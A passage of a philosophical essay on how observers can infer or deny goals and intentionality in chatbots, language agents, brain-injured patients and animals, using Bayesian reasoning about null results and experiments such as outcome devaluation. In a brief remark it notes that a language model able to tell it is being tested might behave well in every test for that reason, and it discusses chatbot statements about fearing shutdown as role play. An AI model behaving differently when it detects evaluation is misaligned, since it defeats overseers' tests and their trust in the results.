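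Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a human being, it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute intentionality to it, "pending some reason not to". But if we discovered that a man inside the robot produced all its behaviour by shuffling symbols he did not understand, Searle says we would no longer have any reason to attribute a mind to it. This argument undercuts the evidence from behaviour, which is good until we learn what produces the behaviour. Searle also makes the stronger claim that the robot has no intentional states at all, and that a computer's understanding is "zero" rather than partial or incomplete.

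Searle relies on the principle that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality. Even if that is true, a computer running a program might still have intentionality, just as many mammals are dogs although being a mammal isn't enough to make an animal a dog. Searle himself says that human beings run any number of programs, and think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as concluding only that no digital computer understands Chinese "solely on that basis", meaning by running a program. To deny that a particular computer understands, he has to add that nothing else about it produces understanding as a brain does. He thinks that brains produce intentionality through their biology, as plants carry out photosynthesis, but allows that Martians might have it too, even if their brains are made of different stuff. He calls whether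 they do an empirical question, but proposes no test that would answer it for Martians or for computers.

He says we attribute intentionality to dogs and apes because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to ourselves, with eyes, noses and skin. This suggests he would look for the same two things in other cases. The second reason is close to Spaemann's appeal to kinship. A computer isn't made of similar stuff, but that only removes one reason to attribute intentionality to it and doesn't give us a reason to deny it.

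### The octopus and the missing world

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model can't learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. At first its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. According to Bender and Koller, its earlier replies made sense only because she had supplied the meaning herself.

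Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns the world outside language. A system that learns only from form (strings of symbols) never encounters what speakers use those strings to communicate. They conclude that it has no way to learn what the symbols mean.

Bender and Koller's octopus fails a test of behaviour because it can't say how to fend off a bear. Language models can now pass tests like this, and a current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because people have written a lot about bears and the octopus had read none of it. But if they would still deny that the chatbot knows what its words mean, their reason is how it learned, not how it behaves. Their argument would therefore not cover a model that learned from pictures as well as text.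 Searle's would, because he argues that signals from a robot's television camera would only give the man in the room more symbols to shuffle. Searle therefore disagrees with Bender and Koller about what a machine would need in order to mean something.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, combine a claim about how the models work with the claim that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, and her listeners take her to mean the equipment, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will nevertheless judge it false, because she meant the animal. They then argue that every word could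 have countless other meanings, so intentions are needed to settle what any word means, not only the ambiguous ones.

Their second claim is that language models have no such intentions, not even implicit ones of the kind a child might have. They give several reasons:

- A model breaks text into tokens, short sequences of characters that often don't match words or other units of meaning.
- It encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to an animal or to equipment.
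- A network of the same design could process protein sequences or a fish's brain activity, and nothing in the vectors shows which kind of data they stand for.
- Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so any implicit intentions the model had would be intentions to predict tokens.

The vector for "bat" is the same in every sentence only at the first step. In a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, each later layer adjusts a token's vector based on the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves comes to differ from the one in a sentence about cricket. This removes one reason to think that a model could not tell the two senses apart, though it doesn't show that either vector refers to anything.

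The coin experiments weaken the point about training, because they suggest that what training rewards is a poor guide to what a system has learned to pursue. A model rewarded for predicting tokens need not be aiming at prediction. If it were, it would have an intention directed at a token. The chatbot would then have both a goal and intentionality, even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that its sentences have no literal meaning.

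### Words that come with a history

Other philosophers think that a model's words have meaning even if the model knows nothing about the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with ants whose tracks in the sand spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A logic student, Luke, sends the same sentence in a text message. The tracks mean nothing, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has just learned Peano's name from a short article that made the same mistake, so his one substantial belief about Peano is false, and true of Gödel instead. His word still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

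Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. It goes back to the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, and Cappelen and Dever apply it to AI in *Making AI Intelligible*. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but if such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he says something false, so his word must already refer to beeches. If a speaker can refer to beeches without being able to recognise them, a model's lack of experience with trees doesn't prevent its words from referring to them. The model learned from strings of symbols, but people had used those strings to talk about trees.

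Bender and Koller ask whether a system could learn what words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen ask the slightly different question of whether the system's words refer, even if it doesn't know that they do. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and they don't claim to have shown decisively that even its words do. So someone could accept their externalism and still say that a language model's words are about Peano in the way that a library book's words are, with nothing in the model directed at him.

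Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this to argue that reference still requires intentions even if externalism is true. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that a thin, implicit intention to follow the community's usage may be required. They think that Luke has this intention and ants don't, and they leave open whether language models do, which they consider a hard case. They warn only against expecting more of a model than of a child who uses names successfully but could not explain what a speech community is.

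Whether the word "Peano" refers when a model produces it may depend on whether the model has even a very thin intention, so the dispute about reference leads back to the dispute about minds. Reading more of the model's sentences about Peano won't reveal whether it has such an intention, because they would look the same either way.

### Talk, action and role play

More conversation will not settle whether a system has intentionality, but what it says can be stronger evidence when its actions match. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say that beliefs and desires require both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. A model that writes "I want to protect the files" and then deletes them at the first opportunity has shown little sign of a disposition to protect them.

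Language agents come closer to showing intentionality. *AI Wellbeing* applies the philosopher Jerry Fodor's condition that the generalisations of everyday psychology should be largely true of a system's states. One example is that people who want something, and believe that an action will get it, tend to take that action. Designers build language agents so that their stored English sentences work roughly this way. An agent that records "the shop has milk" and "get milk", and then goes to the shop, has done more than produce human-sounding text, because the sentences helped determine where it went. The gaming problem therefore has less force against language agents than against LaMDA's talk of death.

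Chatbots usually have much less of this kind of consistency. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that people should think of a chatbot as playing a role, as an improvising actor does. A chatbot's statement that it fears being turned off is what the character it is playing would say, and its training text includes many stories about machines that don't want to die. On this account, the words are evidence about the character, and one can't simply infer the model's own states from them. But an actor playing a frightened man also has his own beliefs and goals, such as getting through the scene, so a model's role-playing doesn't show that it has no beliefs or goals of its own.

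Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate their view with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. A person who agreed to this would normally choose an object at the start. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object. The player can then have it generate that reply again from exactly the same conversation, and it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. If it had chosen one object at the start, it should have named that object each time.

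This behaviour is evidence that the chatbot had made no choice, because we would expect it if there were no choice but not if there were one. The evidence covers only one chatbot, one game and one supposed choice. A model that can write private notes before it replies could write down "teapot" at the start and keep to it, and a player who saw only its answers could discover this by regenerating the final reply repeatedly.

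## When a missing response is evidence of absence

The chatbot in the game of twenty questions gave the player some evidence by naming two different objects. In most tests for a goal, the observer finds only that an expected sign is missing. The usual objection is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

The more likely you were to see something if it was there, the stronger the evidence that it is absent when you don't see it. A man who opens his fridge and sees no milk has excellent evidence that there is none. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false as a general rule, though it is right about a man who hasn't opened the fridge and is a useful warning to one who only glanced at it from the doorway.

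### What a null result does to the odds

Suppose the observer at the grid lets the agent run low on energy, puts it down near the food and watches whether it goes there. Going there is the sign, and a null result is a trial in which the sign doesn't appear. Two numbers describe her test. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability of the sign if the agent has the goal. Its false-positive rate, f, is the probability of the sign if the agent lacks the goal, since an agent with no interest in food might still blunder onto it. If p is the probability she gave to the goal beforehand, Bayes' theorem tells her what probability to give it after a null result:

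p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that the agent has the goal and the test missed it. The denominator adds to this the chance that the agent lacks the goal and the test correctly showed nothing.

The odds of a goal are the probability that the system has it divided by the probability that it doesn't. A null result multiplies these odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the probability of seeing the sign if the system has the goal and f is the probability of seeing it if the system doesn't. This fraction is less than one exactly when s is greater than f, so a null result makes the goal less probable if and only if the sign was more likely with the goal than without it.

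When s and f are equal, a null result doesn't change the probability of the goal, as with the mouse in a grid without cheese. When f is greater than s, a null result makes the goal more probable. For example, a shoplifter who has noticed the store detective may keep her hands further from her pockets than an honest customer would.

In an essay on Read the Sequences, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a shorter proof. The probability of a hypothesis before a test is a weighted average of its probability if the sign appears and its probability if the sign doesn't. So if the sign would raise the probability, its absence must lower it. People sometimes treat both a sign and its absence as evidence for the same hypothesis. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous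 sign in the whole situation. He would surely have taken sabotage as evidence of a plot, so he should have taken its absence as at least slight evidence against one.

Failing to find evidence for a hypothesis can be only very slight evidence against it. *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (Sober, 2009) discusses the example of a fossil intermediate in form between two living species, which would be evidence that they share an ancestor. Sober uses the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose palaeontologists had a 1 in 100 chance of finding the fossil if the species share an ancestor and a 1 in 10,000 chance if they don't. Finding it would favour a shared ancestor by a factor of 100, while not finding it would favour separate ancestry by a factor of only about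 1.01. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore nearly right about fossils, because so few creatures leave any, but it is badly wrong when a search would almost certainly have found the thing if it were there.

Some philosophers think probabilities don't fully capture what scientists do when they argue from absence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer criticises the view that failing to find something counts as evidence of absence only when people strongly expected to find it. Researchers who study the distant past seldom have such strong expectations, but they still argue from absence. Brewer thinks they are right to, because the argument gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect the main hypothesis to what they should find.

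Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Bayes' theorem, which requires only that the sign be more likely with the goal than without it, even if the sign isn't likely. But Brewer's point about auxiliary hypotheses is still useful to the observer at the grid. When the agent ignores the food, she should ask whether it was hungry, whether it could detect the food, and whether a wall was in the way, because each of these affects the sensitivity of her test.

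### One null result, then three

Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent wants the food. Her test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and never gives a false positive. Among 1,000 such agents, about 500 would have the goal, and about 400 of those would go to the food. The other 100 would not, and neither would the 500 that lack the goal. About 100 of the 600 null results would therefore come from agents that want the food, so one null result lowers the probability of the goal from 50 per cent to 16.7 per cent.

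Her conclusion depends largely on how likely she thought the goal was before the test. If she had thought it 90 per cent likely, the same null result would lower her estimate to 64 per cent, and she should still think the goal more likely than not. An initial estimate of 10 per cent would fall to about 2 per cent.

Repeating the test strengthens the evidence. If each miss happens by chance, independently of the others, a second round catches 80 of the 100 agents that the first round missed, and a third catches 16 of the remaining 20. Only 4 of the 504 agents with three null results then have the goal, so three null results lower the probability that an agent has the goal from 50 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

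But the misses may not be due to chance. Suppose that no test in the set can reveal one goal in five, and that every test catches all the others. For example, a fifth of the agents that want food might go to it only in the dark, while the observer always works with the lights on. Her first test still catches 400 agents out of 500, but no later test catches any of the remaining 100. The probability stays at 16.7 per cent however many tests she runs.

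The table compares these cases with an intermediate case, where one goal in ten is hidden from every test and each test detects eight-ninths of the rest. In all three cases, a single test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent.

| Null results in a row | All misses independent | Half the misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.2% | 16.7% |
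| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.1% | 16.7% |

After one test, the observer can't tell which column describes her case, and she would publish the same sensitivity in each. After ten tests, the columns differ by a factor of about a million. A researcher who reports only that a system passed ten tests has therefore left out the most important fact, which is whether the cause of the first pass would also make the system pass the other nine.

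Sober's paper illustrates the same problem with an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes a lake with a net and finds that every fish in the catch is more than ten inches long. If the holes in the net let all smaller fish through, the catch is no evidence that the lake has no small fish, even if he casts the net a hundred times. He would learn more from a net with finer mesh than from those hundred casts. For the same reason, the observer at the grid should vary conditions that might matter to a hidden goal, such as the light, the time of day or the kind of food.

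She could also check directly whether misses are shared by running every test on agents she already knows want food. The misses are shared if every test misses the same agents, and close to independent if each test misses different ones. This is harder with language models, partly because a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well in every test for that reason.

### The rule of three

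Sometimes nobody knows the sensitivity of a test, but there is a long record in which nothing happened. Statisticians have a quick way to say what such a record rules out. If an event didn't occur in n trials, its rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the event has probability r in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest r that still leaves a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no events. For small r, this limit is close to 3/n. With 20 trials, the exact limit is 13.9 per cent and the rule gives 15 per cent. With 1,000 trials, both are about 0.3 per cent.

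A limit of 0.3 per cent may not be reassuring if the system is used often. If a chatbot never tries to deceive anyone in 1,000 observed conversations, and then has a million conversations a day, the record is compatible with 3,000 attempts a day.

The rule also holds only if later cases resemble the trials. Suppose someone had watched Langosco and colleagues' agent, described earlier, in 1,000 levels of the kind it trained on, with the coin always at the right-hand end, and had seen it reach the coin every time. Using the rule, she would have concluded that it misses the coin in at most 0.3 per cent of levels. That would have been true of levels like those, but false once the researchers moved the coin. Trials with the coin in one place give almost no evidence about levels with the coin somewhere else.

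The rule is safer when the observer uses it to check a test. Suppose she tries her food test on 300 agents that she knows want food, and it detects the goal in all of them. The miss rate is then at most about 1 per cent, so the sensitivity is at least about 99 per cent. If the new agent is similar to those 300, and she initially gave it a 50 per cent chance of wanting food, one null result lowers that probability to about 1 per cent.

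### Patients who do not move when asked

Neurologists have had to find out how reliable such tests are in people, where a mistake can be fatal. After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this the vegetative state, or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. They test for awareness at the bedside by asking the patient to squeeze a hand or look up, for example. For a long time, repeated failure to respond was the main reason for thinking that a patient was unaware. Spaemann's warning about silence matters most for these patients.

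In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a traffic accident. They put her in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and asked her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her home. A region that helps to plan movements became active when they mentioned tennis, and regions that people use to find their way around became active when they mentioned her home. The researchers could not distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers.

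Imagining tennis because someone has asked you to is about something, and it is also an intentional act in Spaemann's narrow sense. If the patient did this, the bedside examination had failed to detect that she could act intentionally.

Not everyone accepted that she had. According to The Psychologist, Lionel Naccache, a neuroscientist at the French research institute INSERM, warned against generalising from one patient with relatively few lesions to others who typically have massive damage. He also asked why, if she was conscious, she made no deliberate movements, given that the injury had spared the motor pathways. Spaemann reasoned in the same way about the healthy stranger. The weak point in Naccache's argument is the assumption that nothing prevented the woman from moving. In 2015 Davinia Fernández-Espejo and her colleagues reported that another patient, who responded in the scanner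 but not at the bedside, had damage to the fibres that link the thalamus, deep in the brain, to the motor cortex.

The psychologist Daniel Greenberg raised a different doubt, that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity by itself, without the woman deciding anything. Owen's group replied that the activity lasted the whole half-minute until they told her to rest, a long time for an automatic reaction to a word.

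Martin Monti and his colleagues, including Owen, had a better answer in 2010. They scanned 54 patients and found five who could change their brain activity on request. They then asked one of these five, a young man, six questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. The cue was always the word "answer", so hearing a word about tennis or houses could not have caused the difference in his brain activity. He answered five questions correctly, and the scan showed almost no response to the sixth.

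The sixth question matters as much as the other five because the man had just shown that he could follow instructions, yet he still produced a null result. A researcher who had asked him only that question might have concluded that he wasn't conscious.

Monti's study also suggests that the scanner missed many people. Thirty-one of the 54 patients had a diagnosis of minimally conscious state, which means that they showed definite, though inconsistent, signs of awareness. Only one of them responded in the scanner, along with four of the 23 whose diagnosis was vegetative state. (Further bedside tests then found some sign of awareness in three of the five.)

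### Counting the people each test missed

In the largest study so far, Yelena Bodien and her colleagues pooled results from six centres on 353 patients in 2024. Each patient had a bedside assessment and at least one recording during a task, either in a scanner or by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp. Of the 241 who made no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) followed commands in the recordings. Neurologists call this cognitive motor dissociation.

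The other 112 patients visibly responded to commands, but the analysis detected a response in the recordings of only 43 of them, or 38 per cent. The Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024) reports the researchers' explanation that the tasks were hard. Someone who can squeeze a hand when asked may not be able to repeatedly start and stop imagining tennis for several minutes in a noisy machine.

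These 112 patients give an estimate of the recordings' sensitivity, because nobody doubts that they could follow commands. If the recordings also detected 38 per cent of the patients who could follow commands but did not move, the 60 they detected would come from a total of about 156. The other 96 or so would be among the 181 patients who showed no response at the bedside or in the recordings, so a patient with two null results would still be about as likely as not to be following instructions.

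That last figure assumes that the recordings work equally well in both groups and that the two kinds of test fail for unrelated reasons, so it shouldn't be taken as a finding. Every test in the study began with an instruction, usually a spoken one. A patient who is deaf, or whose injury destroyed her understanding of language, might be fully aware and still fail all of them. A patient who understood but didn't feel like cooperating might fail them too. Such patients are like the agents that seek food only in the dark, and more scans of the same kind won't detect them. The calculation also covers only who follows commands, and some people have intentions but don't follow commands.

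The 25 per cent figure may also not hold for unresponsive patients in general because, according to the Harvard Gazette, many patients joined the study after relatives heard about it and contacted the researchers. Later articles give similar figures, but these are probably not separate confirmations. *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury* puts the incidence at 15 to 25 per cent, and higher after traumatic brain injury, while *Can she hear me?* gives up to one in four. The upper end matches Bodien's result, and the lower end matches a 2019 American study by Jan Claassen and his colleagues, which found a response in 16 of 104 patients with recent injuries.

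Other studies use near-infrared light, which passes through the skull, to measure how much oxygen the blood carries. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* describes the largest study of this kind to ask patients to follow commands. It found covert awareness in 7 of 50 patients who showed none in their behaviour, and these seven were more likely to do well later.

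### Responses to commands that nobody gave

The calculation that found so many undetected patients also assumed that the recordings never produce false positives. That assumption now looks unsafe for at least some methods. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published methods for finding such responses in EEG and ran them on recordings in which the patients were given no commands, so every positive result was false.

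Three of the ten methods found responses in 14 to 23 per cent of 974 patients, and in a similar share of 730 new ones. The same three found responses in 12 to 27 per cent of people who had been in a coma for a day after cardiac arrest. The other seven methods did much better, finding responses in zero to 7 per cent of the first 974 patients.

Repeating a test makes false alarms more likely, and with enough repeats nearly anybody will eventually test positive. One method allows a patient more than one attempt and counts any success. Under this method, 14 per cent of patients tested positive with a single run and 63 per cent with seven. If false alarms occurred independently at the single-run rate, seven runs would produce about 65 per cent, so the positives seem to have accumulated almost entirely by chance.

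Gorenshtein and colleagues found that one of the three methods produced excess false positives because it made the common mistake of treating several measurements from the same command as independent. Measurements taken moments apart tend to rise and fall together. Counting whole commands instead cut the false positives in new patients from 23 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The corrected method still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between rest and imagining a movement. It was far worse at distinguishing imagined movements of the left hand from those of the right, so it may detect some kind of effort rather than the particular movement the patient was asked to imagine.

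This work is a preprint, and a second attempt to rebuild two of the methods from the same publications gave very different results. Gorenshtein and his colleagues say they have not shown any patient in the original studies to be a false positive, and they did not test the scanner methods that Owen and Monti used. But their results show how heavily the estimate of hidden followers depends on the false-positive rate. If 10 per cent of patients who weren't following commands had tested positive in Bodien's study, the share of followers among the 181 would fall from 53 per cent to 43 per cent. At a rate of 20 per cent, it would fall to 22 per cent, and at 25 per cent there need not have been any hidden followers.

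That extreme is hard to believe, given the young man's correct answers and what happens to patients afterwards. A year later, 44 per cent of the patients in Claassen's study who had responded in the recordings could manage on their own for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14 per cent of those who had not. Pure noise wouldn't predict recovery. The recordings might still identify patients with healthier brains without identifying those who understood the request, and Gorenshtein and colleagues rightly say that a link with recovery doesn't validate a test of consciousness.

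They also report that one of the methods with few false positives found a response in only 9 of 47 awake patients who had recently had a stroke and were asked to imagine moving a hand. If all 47 were trying, which nobody could check, the test detected 19 per cent of them, with a false-positive rate of about 3 per cent. At those rates, a null result lowers a 50 per cent probability to about 45 per cent.

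European and American guidelines recommend the recordings only weakly, and the Harvard Gazette notes that most centres can't provide them. A doctor who treats a null result as proof of absence may therefore be relying on a test whose sensitivity nobody has measured in patients like hers.

### How confident a denial can be

The claim that absence can never be certified is partly right. A null result rules out a goal with certainty only if the test never misses, and no finite number of trials can establish that. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1 per cent after 300 successes without a miss and 0.1 per cent after 3,000, but it never reaches zero. If "certify" means prove, Spaemann is right, although the absence of the milk can't be proved either.

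An observer can be highly confident that a goal is absent when her test nearly always detects it in systems known to have it, when she has reason to think the new system resembles them, and when she wasn't nearly sure at the start that the goal was there. All three conditions hold for a simple agent in a grid that she can starve, move and run again a thousand times. Most doctors have had none of them with an unresponsive patient, and Bodien's results suggest that they were often too confident. Spaemann advised caution about such patients ten years before Owen's scan, and his caution was right for some of them.

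His comparative claim, that people can be more certain of intentional acts than of their absence, depends on the test. It holds if the test sometimes misses intentional acts but never gives a false alarm, because one positive result then settles the question, while no number of null results can. It need not hold if the test can give false alarms. For example, a test might have a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 23 per cent, the rate for the worst of the EEG methods in patients who had received no commands. If an observer is initially 50 per cent confident that a patient followed a command, a positive result raises her confidence to 78 per cent, whereas a null result makes her 79 per cent confident that the patient didn't follow it.

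## How an experiment can show that a particular goal is absent

An observer who suspects a particular goal can test for it by changing the agent's situation. Suppose the agent in the grid keeps going to a corner that contains food and is also brightly lit. Its trips fit a goal of reaching food and a goal of reaching light equally well, so watching more trips would not help her choose between them. But she can move the food to a dark corner. If the agent can tell where the food has gone and still heads for the light, it was probably not after the food. She can also leave the food where it is and feed the agent until it has had enough. If it keeps making the trip, food was probably not the reason.

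In both experiments, a goal is defined as an outcome that affects behaviour. The observer either separates the supposed goal from whatever usually accompanies it and sees whether the behaviour is still directed at it, or changes the goal's value and sees whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues that data that fit a hypothesis are good evidence for it only if they come from a test that could have shown the hypothesis to be false if it was false. If an agent goes to a corner that has both food and light, its trips don't meet this standard as evidence that it is after the food, but its trips after the food has moved do. Even then, the test can only distinguish between hypotheses that predict different behaviour. Food and its smell move together, so moving the food can't show which of them the agent is after. Halina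 finds a similar limit in experiments on whether animals understand what others are thinking. The results could have counted against the hypothesis that they do, but not against the rival hypothesis that they merely read behaviour.

### Making the food bad

Psychologists call the experiment that changes an outcome's value "outcome devaluation". In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then made one group of rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and another group ill after eating the free food. Rats avoid a food if they fell ill after eating it, so the first group no longer wanted the food they had pressed the lever to get.

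The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. If presses had still produced food, a rat might have slowed down because each press brought something nasty, even if it had never pressed for the sake of the food. Without the food, for the aversion to reduce its pressing, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others, which shows that the food was a goal of their pressing. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

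Christopher Adams got a different result in 1982 when he trained rats for longer. He gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets they had earned by pressing a lever, then tested them with the lever no longer producing pellets. Among rats that had earned 100 pellets, those with the aversion pressed less. Among rats that had earned 500, those with the aversion pressed about as much as those without it. The pellets may have stopped being the goal of their pressing, but the rats would also have kept pressing if they had never learned the aversion. To check this, Adams let the lever produce pellets again, and the rats with the aversion would not work for them. They had therefore learned the aversion, but it had not affected their pressing in the test without pellets.

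That last step turns weak evidence of absence into a good case that the overtrained rats pressed out of habit, meaning that the sight of the lever set off the pressing regardless of how much they wanted the pellets. The conclusion is only that they were not pressing for those pellets, since they still wanted food in general.

The effect of devaluing the food also depends on how the lever delivers it. Devaluation tends to reduce pressing more when the number of presses determines how much food the rat gets than when a press produces food only once an unpredictable time has passed. Pressing faster brings more food in the first arrangement but makes little difference in the second. Two rats may therefore press similar levers that deliver the same food, with only one of them pressing to get it.

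A devaluation test can also fail because the experimenter has not changed the outcome's value. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give the example of rats that learn to work for sugar solution while hungry and are then made thirsty. The switch changes what the rats do only if they have already had a chance to consume the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A rat apparently has to find out what something is worth to it in a new state. Until it does, making it thirsty changes its needs but not the value it places on the solution, so a researcher who sees no change in its behaviour cannot conclude that it had not been working for the solution.

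An observer cannot deny a goal just by counting repetitions, because long practice does not always turn goal-directed actions into habits. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that it did so in people who pressed buttons for sweets or savoury snacks and then ate one of these until they were tired of it. After one day of training they pressed less for that food, but after three days they did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five attempts to produce the same effect. Two were independent repeats of Tricomi's experiment, and the others used different tasks. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the value of the outcome in any of the five.

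These failures undermine the shortcut of assuming that a well-practised action has lost its old goal. The devaluation test itself worked as it should, by revealing that people still cared about the outcome. To show that the goal is gone, an observer still has to change the value of the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. The failures are also null results, though, and a few days of pressing buttons may be too little to create a habit like the ones people build up over years.

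### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, changed what an animal had to do to get food without changing the food's value. He put hungry young chicks in a straight runway with a familiar food cup, which a motor moved in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for 20 of the chicks and half as far for the other 20.

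Suppose a chick in the first group starts 10 centimetres from the cup and walks 10 centimetres towards it. The cup moves 20 centimetres in the same direction, leaving a gap of 20 centimetres. If the chick instead walks 10 centimetres away from the cup, the cup moves 20 centimetres after it and catches up. The chick can therefore reach the food only by walking away from it. A chick in the second group can reach the food by walking towards it, although it has to walk 20 centimetres to cover a gap of 10.

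Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. Within each group, half the chicks saw only the cup move, and the other half saw everything around them move with it. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks reached it in 99 per cent of trials if it moved alone and in 94 per cent if their surroundings moved too. When it moved twice as far as the chick, the figures were 35 and 22 per cent. These chicks kept running after the cup, which drove it away, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell.

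At the end, Hershberger switched off the motor, and every group reached the food in at least 96 per cent of trials. The chicks that had failed so often could therefore walk to a food cup, and they still wanted the food.

One of them, Chick No. 3, found a way to reach the food even though his whole surroundings moved. He stood sideways in the runway with his head up, apparently looking at a piece of glittery tape above the cup, and sidestepped until the tape was straight in front of him. Then he lowered his head and ate. He succeeded in 54 of his last 60 trials. If he lowered his head too early or too late, he chased the cup away like the other chicks, then stopped and went back to sidestepping.

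Hershberger reversed the effect of approaching food, so his experiment tests whether a chick runs towards food because it expects running to get it there. He kept all the chicks hungry, so he did not test what they would do if the food lost its value. Their failures therefore do not show that they lacked food as a goal.

Hershberger himself thought the running was intentional. In his view, a chick aims to make the food look larger, and its leg movements follow automatically. It can choose what to approach, but it can't choose whatever movements are needed to get there. The automatic movements normally bring the food closer, but in the reversed runway they moved it farther away.

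### Was the running intentional?

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson drew the opposite conclusion in 1990. They held that an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it rests on a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. Devaluing the outcome tests for the desire, and reversing the action's effect tests for the belief. A rat's lever-pressing can pass both tests. But if a chick runs towards food because it believes this will get it the food, it should stop when running drives the food away, and most of Hershberger's chicks did not stop.

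Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation, because one can always blame a failed prediction on a background assumption. They also suggested that the chicks might have kept their belief because they still reached the food in about 30 per cent of trials. And they thought that Heyes and Dickinson paid too little attention to the conditions in which animals evolved. Outside a laboratory, food doesn't move away from a chick at twice the chick's speed, or follow the chick when it leaves, so failing to cope with such food may be little evidence of what a chick believes elsewhere. Bekoff and Allen (1997), in *Cognitive Ethology*, explain that ethologists favour studying animals in near-natural conditions because that is where selection shaped their behaviour.

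In their reply, Heyes and Dickinson agree that unchanged behaviour might mean that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. But they use a pigeon's behaviour to answer the suggestion about occasional success. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. After a while it stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had been pecking to get food, being fed when it did not peck should have discouraged it from pecking, but this made it start again.

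The pigeon's pecking is strong evidence that it does not believe pecking produces food. It is harder to tell whether the chicks were behaving the same way. The chicks for which only the cup moved improved and then got worse, as one would expect from the pigeon's cycle, but Hershberger explained this differently. These chicks had learned to walk to the tape that marked where the cup would meet them, and as they grew more skilled they began to turn towards the cup too soon. He thought they were torn between two places they wanted to reach.

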